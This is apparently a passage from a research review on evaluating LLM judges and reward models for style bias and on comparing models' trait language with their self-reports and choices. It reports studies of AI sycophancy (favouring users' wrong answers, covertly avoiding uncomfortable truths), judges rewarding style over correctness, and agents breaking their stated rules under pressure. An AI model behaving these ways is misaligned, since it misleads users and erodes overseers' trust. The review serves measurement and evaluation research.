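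"Flattery" may also be too broad a factor. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People trusted a chatbot more when they found it more excited (correlations of about 0.25) and less when they found it more obsequious (−0.26 and −0.34). Trust had almost no association with uncritical agreement. A test that combined all three could show no effect on trust even if two of them mattered, because their opposite effects could cancel out.

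Testing only two levels of a trait can also hide effects, such as a peak between them. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) varied responses from critical to extremely sycophantic and found that trust and perceived competence didn't change in a straight line. It suggests that moderate validation may have raised both.

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour agreement with the user, even without praise. They added a wrong suggestion to questions that each model could otherwise answer correctly. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The method that had corrected the penalty for doubt didn't work here, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks.

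### When people value the phrases too

A preference for or against a phrase may be reasonable, because the phrase can carry information. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%, so a reader who can't check the facts would be right to trust the hedged answers less. In insertion experiments, the researcher adds "I may be wrong" regardless of how uncertain the model was, so this sensible habit can look like a bias. The preference is harder to defend on EMBER's factual questions, because the judge had the reference answer.

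Hedges can also help people when they mark statements that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) added hedges only where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of those errors fell from 59% to 34%, with no clear change for correct statements. When the system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct statements, and people became no better at telling correct statements from incorrect ones.

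Comparing a judge with people shows whether it can stand in for those people on that task. If the aim is to match Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters, the comparison can justify leaving their reward models' preference for structure uncorrected. But the comparison has to isolate the effect of the phrase. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers on the original papers more closely than the humans agreed with each other (0.882 against 0.835 on the measure in *Style over Substance?*), yet it had the strongest preference of the six models for confident rewrites.

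The task also matters. EMBER's human judges were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. They were grading correctness against a reference answer, and people who can ignore a hedge in that task may not ignore it when choosing the answer they prefer.

Human choices also can't show that a preference is good for the people who hold it. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers overlooked errors in assertive answers, and a judge that copied them perfectly would overlook the same errors. In the experiment on sycophancy and human-like style, the responses that people rated higher also made them 1.4 points less willing to repair a conflict with another person. To find out whether "I may be wrong" should be rewarded in the sand example, researchers would have to record whether users who read it were more likely to check the weight before loading the trailer.

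## Testing judges for sensitivity to substance as well as indifference to style

A judge that gives every answer seven out of ten has no style bias. Adding "I may be wrong" to the sand answer leaves its score at seven, but so does changing the correct 1,600 kilograms to 600. This judge would get a perfect result on a test that varies only the style. Researchers also have to vary the substance and check that the score changes.

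Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, tested models that judge research ideas for both sensitivity to substance and indifference to style. To build their benchmark, SciStyleBench, they took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them. Each idea has 15 versions.

| Group | Versions |
|---|---|
| Reference | Original, paraphrase, plain (rhetoric removed) |
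| Style only | Verbose, grand narrative, overconfident, stress on novelty, stress on applications |
| Substance | Hollow (support removed), flawed (logical weakness added), enriched (information added) |
| Mixed | Hollow with grand and novel claims, flawed and overconfident, enriched and verbose, three kinds of hype together |

### Three measures

The Style Bias Index (SBI) measures how much a change of style alone moves the score:

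SBI = average of |(styled score − plain score) − (paraphrase score − plain score)|

The plain score cancels, so the index is just the average gap between the styled version and the paraphrase. Lower is better. The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) uses pairs that differ in substance, namely enriched against plain, plain against hollow and plain against flawed:

SRR = pairs where the stronger version scores higher / all such pairs

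The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) sets a good idea in plain words against a weak one in persuasive words:

AWR = pairs where the good, plain idea scores higher / all such pairs

Suppose two judges score eight versions of one idea out of ten.

| Version | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 7 | 6 |
| Plain | 7 | 6 |
| Verbose | 7 | 7 |
| Enriched | 7 | 8 |
| Hollow | 7 | 3 |
| Flawed | 7 | 4 |
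| Hollow with grand claims | 8 | 5 |
| Flawed and overconfident | 7 | 5 |

Only the verbose version here changes style alone, so judge A has an SBI of 0 and judge B an SBI of 1. But A never scores the stronger version higher, so its SRR is 0 out of 3 and its AWR is 0 out of 2. Judge B gets all five pairs right. Although B rewards verbosity, it is still the better judge for choosing which ideas to fund.

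Real judges can behave like A. In one setting, OpenReviewer, a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned to review papers, had an SBI of 0.078, which looks excellent, but its SRR and AWR were both exactly zero.

### Results with and without a style detector

Ji and colleagues also trained a small model to detect style. For each idea, its output gives the judge the text's style, how far that style is from neutral, and what not to reward. The table shows each general-purpose judge's results without the detector, then with it, averaged over three settings.

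| Judge | SBI (lower is better) | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.12 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.83 |
| Average | 0.566 → 0.501 | 0.504 → 0.759 | 0.554 → 0.899 |

The detector helped mainly with substance. It made the two larger judges more sensitive to style, and the average SBI fell only because the two smaller judges improved. Simply telling judges to consider the influence of style had little effect (0.581, 0.551 and 0.571).

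The SRR formula requires a strictly higher score, so a tie counts as a miss. An SRR of 0.504 could therefore reflect either guessing or frequent ties. A judge that ranks half the pairs correctly and ties on the rest gets 0.5, as does a judge that never ties and picks at random. Giving half credit for ties would separate them, at 0.75 and 0.5. Llama's 0.14 is far below chance, so it must have tied often or preferred the weaker version. Counting ties as misses also lowers the AWR.

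A high AWR can also be misleading. The persuasive version in each pair is always the weaker idea, so a judge can get a perfect AWR by marking down anything persuasive, without assessing the ideas. This seems to have happened when a large language model, rather than the trained detector, supplied the style warnings. Qwen3.5-4B then had a perfect AWR in all three settings, but its SRR fell from 0.80 to 0.50 and its SBI doubled to 1.28.

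In the three settings, the judge sees no literature, a fixed set of abstracts from the idea's field, or the 50 abstracts most relevant to the idea. Moving from no literature to the most relevant abstracts cut the average SBI from 0.732 to 0.323, but the SRR also fell, from 0.538 to 0.443, and the AWR from 0.583 to 0.533. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the SBI fell from 0.487 to 0.202 and the SRR from 0.76 to 0.40. The literature had mostly made this judge less responsive to everything, so the drop in SBI alone would wrongly suggest that it had become more reliable.

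### Problems with the construction

The verbose version "expands the description with additional detail", and that detail can be substantive, so a judge that scores it higher may be responding to a better-specified idea. *BabelJudge* (2026), which tests judges in several languages, avoids this problem by lengthening answers with repeated sentences, much as Hu and colleagues did by pasting an answer three times. Repetition can't add information, but few real answers are wordy in that way.

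Ji and colleagues had two annotators check whether the rewrites preserved the substance. They found that 92.5% of the verbose versions did, and 87.5% of those with three kinds of hype. These rates are good, but the published breakdown covers only paraphrases, plain versions and changes of style. It leaves out the hollow, flawed and enriched versions, which the SRR depends on.

Those versions also differ in style. The enriched version is probably longer because it adds information, so a judge that favours longer answers gets credit for recognising substance. The hollow version keeps the persuasive wording that the plain version loses, so comparing them partly repeats the adversarial test.

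Because DeepSeek-V3 wrote nearly all the texts, those in each comparison share one model's habits, as with double rewriting. A judge's preference for those habits should therefore largely cancel out. But the detector was trained on the same kinds of rewrites as it was tested on, so some of its success may come from recognising how DeepSeek writes a hollow or overconfident idea. A harder test would use ideas that human writers had oversold.

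One weakness of the SBI is that it averages over five criteria, including clarity, which a change in wording ought to affect. Clarity had the largest style effect (1.185). If that figure covers the same judges and settings as the average of 0.566, the other four criteria average about 0.41.

The index also counts random variation as bias, because it takes absolute differences. If a judge's repeated scores for one text are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, two scores will differ by 2σ/√π on average. With σ at 0.5 points, a judge unaffected by style would have an SBI of about 0.56. Scoring the paraphrase twice would show how much of the index is noise.

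### Markdown and length in *Judging the Judges*

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models from 2024 and 2025 on 375 controlled pairs. Only 100 of these concern style, and they consist of 50 distinct pairs, each shown in both orders. Each pair has the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, so an unbiased judge should call a tie.

style bias = share of verdicts for Markdown − share of verdicts for prose

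Before any mitigation, the bias toward Markdown ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people, one of them Soumik, judged 30 of the pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time, which corresponds to a bias of 0.14. The four judges other than GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is tiny, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40-point gap from the human rate is hard to attribute to chance. Some of the preference may be reasonable. The preference was strongest for technical and factual questions and weakest for creative writing, and Soumik notes that structure may make technical answers easier to read.

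Soumik tested whether judges ignore padding and whether they notice missing content. In 50 pairs, a model had expanded an answer without adding new facts. In another 25, a script had cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer was better.

| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer when expanded | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
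| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

A judge that always picks the longer answer would pass the second test perfectly, so that result means little without the first test. Claude's results on the two tests together are the most convincing evidence here that a judge responded to completeness and not just length.

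Having judges reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced the style bias most consistently, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. But it moved GPT-4o from near neutrality on length to a bias of +0.26. A combined method, which added a scoring rubric and ran each comparison in both orders, raised agreement with human votes from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude's preference for Markdown rose slightly, to 0.73, so agreement with people can improve a lot without any reduction in style bias.

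Judging each pair in both orders and calling a tie when the verdicts conflicted lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% on LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. The method discarded correct verdicts, and a low SBI can hide the same loss of sensitivity.

Even smaller changes in layout can affect scores. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) changed only blank lines, spacing and indentation in some tests, and in others rewrote answers so that the correct verdict should flip. On two of the three benchmarks where they tested layout, judges did worst on the layout changes. Each of these tests used about ten samples, so the results are only a rough indication.

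### Crossing correctness with layout

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test for reward models that avoids several of SciStyleBench's problems. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer has a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed Markdown version. Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt.

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, Markdown |
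|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The right answer has the richer layout in the easy pairs, and the wrong answer has it in the hard pairs. A reward model that ignores layout should have the same accuracy in all three groups, and one that gives every answer the same score gets zero in all three.

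In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to an answer that correctly says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a copy with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66. The error had lowered the score by only 0.01, so even a small reward for length was enough to reverse the ranking.

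Accuracy on the hard pairs gets the most attention, but it has the same weakness as the AWR, because a reward model can raise it by penalizing rich layouts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, show how much the other columns matter. They reweighted a reward model's training pairs, aiming to make it better on hard pairs and worse on easy ones. The table shows their result beside two models from the original study and the best model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained reward models on 26 million curated preference pairs.

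| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, before | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, after | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |
| Best Skywork-Reward-V2 model | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

SOLAR beats the 2024 Skywork model by 23 points on hard pairs because it leans towards plainer answers, but it is worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the layouts match. Wang and colleagues' reweighting gained 14.2 points on hard pairs but lost 14.0 on easy pairs and 1.5 on normal ones, so the reward model became much less biased without getting any better at recognising correct answers. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model improved on all three kinds of pair, which shows that reward models can now do better than the poor scores of 2024.

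RM-Bench has some off-target changes. GPT-4o wrote the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, and a summary of a wrong answer could leave out the error.

### Errors and sarcasm

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared the penalties for bad style and bad substance. They altered one model's answers to Arena-Hard questions and measured how far its win rate against a fixed opponent fell, as a percentage of the original win rate. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the win rate by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. A model with a 50% win rate would drop to 43.5% with the errors and to 2% with the sarcasm.

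This is worrying, but the size of the gap depends on how strong each change was. The researchers changed only one fact per answer but made the whole text sarcastic, and most users would also object to an obnoxious assistant. The 13% figure is more informative than the gap, since an answer with "never" in place of "always" can be useless.

Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to rate style, correctness and other qualities separately. Across models, the style rating correlated at 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.881 for correctness. This doesn't show that style decided the verdicts, because a judge may give high style ratings to whatever it prefers.

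SOS-Bench provides a check that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, because it combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with known answers. Preference training more than doubled the score a judge gave one model on Arena-Hard, from 18.0 to 40.8. On SOS-Bench, the same training raised safety from 43.9 to 48.9 and instruction following from 36.6 to 38.5, but lowered world knowledge from 23.6 to 21.8. The judge's score rose far more than any of the SOS-Bench scores, though such tests don't measure everything that makes an answer useful.

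### Which tests used trait language

RM-Bench and the style pairs in *Judging the Judges* tested only length and layout. SciStyleBench tested rhetoric, and its overconfident version comes close to trait language because it changes how certain the claims sound. Feuer and colleagues' sarcastic answers also display a trait, though not one that developers try to instil. SOS-Bench tests what models know and do rather than how they word their answers.

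EMBER, from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, is still the clearest test of trait language. It samples phrases expressing confidence and doubt according to how often language models use them, so common phrases count for more than rare ones. But it varies correctness but not humble conduct, so it covers only part of the two-by-two design for the sand example.

Indifference is also a worse goal for trait language than for layout, because confident or hedged wording can change the claim itself. If the evidence for an idea is weak, a good reviewer should mark down the overconfident version, but the SBI would count that as bias.

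## Comparing trait words with choices

SciStyleBench, RM-Bench and EMBER all test how well judges and reward models score texts. But even a judge that weighed the phrase "I may be wrong" correctly couldn't show that a model that often uses it is also humble when making decisions. To find out, researchers can count trait markers in the model's writing, measure the same trait through the model's choices in a task, and check whether the two measures agree.

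### Computing the correlation

Suppose a researcher counts the humble phrases in five models' ordinary answers, then uses the look-up test from the sand example to record how often each model checks figures it would otherwise have got wrong.

| Model | Humble phrases per 1,000 words | Wrong figures looked up |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40% |
| B | 4 | 30% |
| C | 6 | 60% |
| D | 8 | 35% |
| E | 10 | 60% |

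The usual measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation:

r = sum of (x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) / √[sum of (x − mean of x)² × sum of (y − mean of y)²]

Here x is the phrase rate, with a mean of 6, and y is the look-up rate, with a mean of 45. The products of their deviations from the means sum to 90, and the squared deviations sum to 40 for x and 800 for y, so r = 90 / √32,000, or about 0.50. An r of 1 would mean that the look-up rate rose in a straight line with the phrase rate, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. Squaring r shows that the two rates share about 25% of their variation.

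Five models are far too few for this correlation to mean much, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.96. Contreras (2026) estimates in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40.

The correlation also does not depend on the overall level of each measure. If every model looked up half as many figures, r would still be 0.50. To judge whether model E is humble enough, a researcher has to look at its row in the table, where it uses the most humble phrases but fails to check 40% of its wrong figures.

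The same calculation can compare prompts or training stages instead of models, but the result then means something different. Comparing prompts tests whether an instruction that changes a model's wording also changes its conduct. Across training stages, measures of wording and conduct may rise together only because training changes many things at once. Counts of markers across releases, such as OpenAI's counts of "goblin", measure only wording, so the comparison would also need a measure of conduct.

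A correlation also needs variation in both measures. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents described how committed they were to their rules and then came under pressure to break them. Every run of every model scored at least 4 for professed commitment, meaning strong or absolute. But compliance under pressure was 97.1% for Gemma and 93.8% for GLM. Since nearly all the agents professed the same commitment, their scores couldn't predict which ones would break a rule.

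### Why unreliable measures lower it

A measure's reliability is how well it would correlate with a repeat of itself. Researchers often estimate it by splitting a model's answers into two random halves, correlating the halves across models and correcting for the smaller samples:

reliability = 2 × (correlation between halves) / (1 + correlation between halves)

Random error in one measure adds variation that the other can't share, so it pulls the correlation towards zero:

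observed r ≈ true r × √(reliability of word count × reliability of choice measure)

If the true correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.75 and 0.40, the expected observed correlation is only 0.60 × √(0.75 × 0.40), or about 0.33. A researcher who expected 0.60 might wrongly conclude that the model's wording was only weakly related to its conduct.

Contreras shows how to check for this problem, although the study compares models' self-descriptions with human ratings rather than words with choices. Twenty-five models rated themselves on statements about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing ambiguous requests. People then rated samples of the models' answers for the same traits. The average correlation between the self-ratings and the human ratings was only 0.09. The human ratings had reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.62, which capped the observable correlations at 0.55 to 0.78.

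Correcting for unreliability raised the correlation for verbosity from 0.40 to 0.71, but the correlations for the other four traits stayed between −0.18 and 0.26. Guardedness, which covers caution and refusals, is the most informative result because people rated it most reliably. Its corrected correlation was still −0.18, so noisy ratings are a poor explanation for the low correlation.

The correction assumes that errors are random, but a count can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. When Contreras counted refusal phrases, models whose answers people found more guarded tended to use fewer of them (r = −0.42). More data would make that count more precise, but it still wouldn't measure guardedness.

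Measurement error can also create an apparent gap between words and conduct. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared agents' stated conclusions with their actions. When a program extracted the conclusions from free text, they conflicted with the actions 26.4% of the time for Claude Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini Flash-Lite. When the agents marked their decisions with an explicit tag, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. Most of the apparent inconsistency came from extraction errors.

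### Word categories and concessions

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, measured both words and conduct in the same agents. They told each agent to be high or low in one of the Big Five traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A highly agreeable agent, for example, was "kind, cooperative, compassionate", and a disagreeable one was "critical, argumentative, harsh". Each agent talked to a partner with no assigned personality in four settings:

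- an icebreaking chat about topics such as free time
- a negotiation in which the agent, as a buyer, wanted a refund
- a survival task in which the two had to agree on the order in which to save five artworks from a fire
- an empathy task in which the partner described a personal problem

Han and colleagues counted words with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program whose dictionary assigns words to categories such as positive emotion, anger and tentativeness. It reports each category as a percentage of the words in a text. It doesn't use context, so "happy" counts as positive emotion even in "I'm not happy".

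To measure conduct, the researchers recorded how often the two agents reached agreement and how much the agent with the assigned personality conceded. In the negotiation, the concession was 100% minus the refund that agent requested. In the survival task, the concession was the total number of places the artworks moved from that agent's original ranking. The partner began with the reverse ranking, so a complete concession would score 12.

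| Setting | Positive-emotion words, high vs low agreeableness | Agreement reached, high vs low agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Icebreaking | 10.3% vs 4.6% | – |
| Negotiation | 10.3% vs 4.6% | 20% vs 0% |
| Survival | 10.4% vs 4.7% | 90% vs 70% |
| Empathy | 10.3% vs 4.7% | – |

Agreeable agents also conceded more. By the end of the negotiation, they had given up over 40% of the refund, compared with less than 10% for disagreeable agents. In the survival task, they moved the artworks by about 6 or 7 places, while disagreeable agents moved them by fewer than 3.

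Words and conduct therefore both changed in the expected direction, but the prompt may explain both. Its instruction to be "cooperative" applies to conduct as well as tone. Comparing all the agents together would produce a strong correlation even if wording had no other connection with concessions, because the agreeable agents used more positive words and conceded more. A better test would check whether, among agents with the same prompt, those that used more positive words also conceded more. The paper does not report correlations between word counts and conduct, either within prompts or across them.

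The setting where personality shows most clearly also depends on which of the paper's text measures is used. A trained classifier, given only the agent's language, separated high and low agents best in icebreaking and less well in negotiation and survival. A judge model that was also given the setting found the largest differences in icebreaking and survival. The judge's instructions mentioned behaviour as well as language, so its scores may partly reflect the concessions. The LIWC counts hardly changed between settings, which is surprising because we'd expect a refund dispute to contain more angry words than a chat about hobbies.

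Some of the results for conduct are also fragile. Every agreement rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests ten conversations per condition. If so, the difference between 90% and 70% is two conversations, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. The figures for neuroticism also look mislabelled. Highly neurotic agents are shown using fewer negative-emotion words than calm ones (2.5% against 4.3% in icebreaking), the opposite of what the trait means.

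Han and colleagues interpret the differences between settings using Whole Trait Theory, which treats a trait as a range of momentary states with a stable average. On this view, an extravert who becomes reserved in a negotiation is adapting to the situation and isn't necessarily being inconsistent. If that also holds for language models, a low correlation between a model's words in one setting and its choices in another may be due to the change of setting. Researchers should therefore measure both in the same setting before concluding that a model's words don't reflect how it behaves.

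### Self-report as a third measure

Self-report is a third kind of measure, alongside trait words and choices. When a model rates statements about itself on a questionnaire, each answer is a number, with no trait words to count, and it isn't a choice in a task that calls for the trait. A model could rate itself as highly humble and check its figures, but never write "I may be wrong".

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared how 12 models trained to follow instructions described themselves with the choices they made. The models completed questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, they decided how many cards to turn over when some carried penalties. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave each model a moral dilemma, recorded its answer, then asked again after a user expressed the opposite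 opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether each model's confidence matched its accuracy.

About 24% of the associations between questionnaire traits and tasks were statistically significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Only 52% of the significant ones went in the direction that studies of people predict, close to the 50% that guessing would give. A model's self-report may therefore carry some information about its conduct, but we can't interpret it as we would a person's. The largest Qwen model was a partial exception, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction.

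The researchers also told the models to be agreeable. The models' self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, with a coefficient of 3.95 in a regression used to detect the prompt. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. It reached 0.32 with other wordings of the prompt, so there may have been a small effect.

This seems to conflict with the large concessions in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, but the tasks differ in how directly the prompt applies to them. It is obvious how an instruction to be cooperative applies to a negotiation, but less clear what a cooperative agent should do when a user disagrees about a moral dilemma.

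Questions about a specific behaviour predict a model's choices better than questions about broad traits. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, showed this with 11 models. The researchers asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether it was generally cautious. They correlated the answers with choices across runs of the same model under different settings. When the questions and the task were in one conversation, the correlations were 0.22 for the card game, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.67 for honesty. The correlations for the Big Five traits were at most 0.07 on these tasks.

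However, when the self-reports and the task share one conversation, the model can see its earlier answers while it does the task. Some of the correlations fell sharply when the two were run in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues also report how well the self-reports from the two setups correlated with each other, and how well the choices did. If we treat those figures as rough reliabilities, the formula gives the largest correlation we could expect between self-reports and choices.

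| Task | Consistency of self-report | Consistency of choices | Largest expected r | Observed r, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.59 | −0.02 | About 0 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.71 | −0.66 |

For honesty, the observed correlation is close to the limit. For sycophancy, nothing could have predicted the choices consistently, because they didn't carry over from one arrangement to the other. Qwen 235B's choices had a correlation of −0.96 between the two arrangements, so the settings where it was most sycophantic in one were those where it was least sycophantic in the other. Repeating the test wouldn't fix this, because the questionnaire was changing the model's behaviour, not just adding random noise.

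A strong correlation does not necessarily mean agreement. In the stereotyping result, stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped associations. The models also differed widely, which the pooled figures don't show. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B had a clearly positive overall correlation when the conversations were separate.

### A hidden choice between manners

Maiya and colleagues tested character training without relying on self-report. They had a model silently choose one of two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and adopt it in its response, and a judge model then guessed which trait it had chosen. With about 150 traits and 25,000 responses, each trait was offered roughly 330 times. The researchers turned the judge's guesses into Elo ratings, the chess system on which the Arena's ratings are modeled, so traits that the judge guessed more often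 rated higher.

The average correlation between the three models' rankings of the traits was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three had learned the "loving" persona. This is good evidence that training made the models' manner more alike. But the correlation only measures agreement between models. It doesn't show whether a model's loving words go with loving decisions, because the test includes no decisions beyond the trait rankings.

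Although the test starts with the model choosing a trait, the judge still has to infer that trait from how the text is written. Nobody knows which trait the model actually picked, so the judge's error rate is unknown. Asking the model to record its choice where the judge couldn't see it would help estimate that rate.

Another problem is that the same model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the example answers for the training and acted as the judge. The three trained models may have converged partly on GLM's way of writing as a loving assistant, which GLM would then recognise easily. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as evaluators may introduce bias and circularity, and recommend human raters and other judges.

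### Choosing a task and then performing it

A model's choice is easier to observe when the model picks a task. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, showed 20 models pairs of questions like those on Quora. Each model named its preferred question on the first line of its response and then had to answer it. Another experiment used professional tasks from different industries as the options. The researchers call these preferences revealed because the model has to do the work it chooses.

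To find out what drove the choices, they had models label 514 questions on 15 features, such as how well written a question was and whether answering it might cause harm. One feature, "uncomfortable truth", was the likelihood that the person asking would not welcome an honest answer. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which each question's strength is the sum of its feature effects:

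P(chooses question A) = logistic[position effect + (sum of A's feature effects) − (sum of B's feature effects)]

Questions rated high for uncomfortable truth scored 310 Elo points below the reference level, with the other features held constant. On the chess scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one at the reference level about 14% of the time. All 20 models showed a strong aversion to these questions. A high risk of harm lowered scores by 120 points, and obscenity lowered them by 463.

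Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model answers something else and so avoids disappointing the user. Counting phrases such as "great question" would not detect this, because the evidence is the answer the model left out.

The aversion is well supported, but calling it sycophancy is a further inference. The models also showed an aversion to questions that asked for ethical judgments or product recommendations. The 15 features didn't include question type, so the uncomfortable-truth effect may partly reflect an aversion to those types of question. But the models preferred questions with a distressed tone, so they weren't simply avoiding emotional conversations.

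Another difficulty is that each model's preferences were estimated from its own labels, and the models disagreed about the "uncomfortable truth" label more than about most others. If a model tends to apply that label to questions it avoids for some other reason, the result is partly circular. Wang and colleagues see the disagreement as support for their claim, because models avoided the questions they themselves had labeled uncomfortable. But the choice of labels matters, since effects estimated from each model's own labels correlated at only 0.64 with those estimated from the majority label.

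A direct check would be to give every model the uncomfortable questions, with no alternative, and have people grade the answers for honesty. If the models that avoid such questions most also soften the truth most when they have to answer, "sycophancy" would be a fair name for what the choices measure. If those models answer honestly, their avoidance would look more like dislike of the task.

### How few direct comparisons there are

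None of these four studies reports a correlation between trait words and choices. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* comes closest, because it measures both in the same agents. *The Personality Illusion* compares choices with questionnaire answers, *Open Character Training* infers a choice from text, and *AI Revealed Preferences* analyses choices without counting trait words.

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, have the data for a much larger comparison. They analysed 27,803 records of agents at work, from 80 models. For each record they calculated 107 language features with LIWC and 211 features of the agent's actions, such as how often it planned or checked a result. They kept only features that were reliable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models. Forty-eight of the language features passed (45%), but only 31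 of the action features did (15%). Many of the action features describe rare combinations of steps, which partly explains why so few passed. Still, the gap suggests that it is harder to find stable measures of an agent's actions than of its language.

The main analysis compares both sets of features with questionnaire answers, not with each other, and those correlations averaged only 0.11 in absolute value. Even the action features depend partly on text, because an annotating model identified actions by quoting what the agent wrote. An agent that silently follows a good plan may therefore score lower for planning than one that announces each step.

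Zhao and colleagues call one of the language factors "responsible", which suggests conduct, but it measures words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks". A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can be trusted with more responsibility. Models that scored higher completed fewer tasks successfully (r = −0.31). Politeness probably isn't the cause, since newer models use this language much less (r = −0.68) and are presumably also more capable.

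*AI Revealed Preferences* also hints that similar writing needn't mean similar conduct. When the models could write about anything, an annotating model described 84% of their essays as "contemplative". When they had free time with a computer and web access, they did quite different things from one another. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical visualisations, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. This is suggestive at best, because tone and activity aren't measures of the same trait.

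Either dataset could allow a direct test. A researcher could count flattering phrases in the 20 models' answers and correlate the counts with how strongly each model avoided uncomfortable truths. With 20 models, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation were about 0.6 or larger. With the 80 models in Zhao and colleagues' data, that threshold would fall to about 0.3.

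### What a choice measures

Comparing trait words with choices assumes that the choices measure the trait, but a task may not measure the trait it is named after. *The Personality Illusion* tests for sycophancy with moral dilemmas that have no objectively correct answer. A model that changes its answer after hearing a user's view might be giving in to pressure, or it might reasonably be treating the view as a new consideration. The task would measure sycophancy better if the user's opinion were plainly wrong.

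The look-up test in the sand example has a similar weakness. A model trained to use tools at every opportunity would look up nearly all its wrong figures, but also nearly all its right ones, so the researcher should record both rates. A model that looks up 60% of its wrong figures and 10% of its right ones is responding to its own uncertainty, while a rate of 60% for both shows only a general tendency to search.

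Another check is to measure the same trait with several tasks, which should rank models similarly. Contreras asked models to rate statements about themselves and to pick the response they would most likely give in a short scenario. For the same intended traits, the two rankings of models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07, so at least one of the tasks must be a poor measure of those traits.

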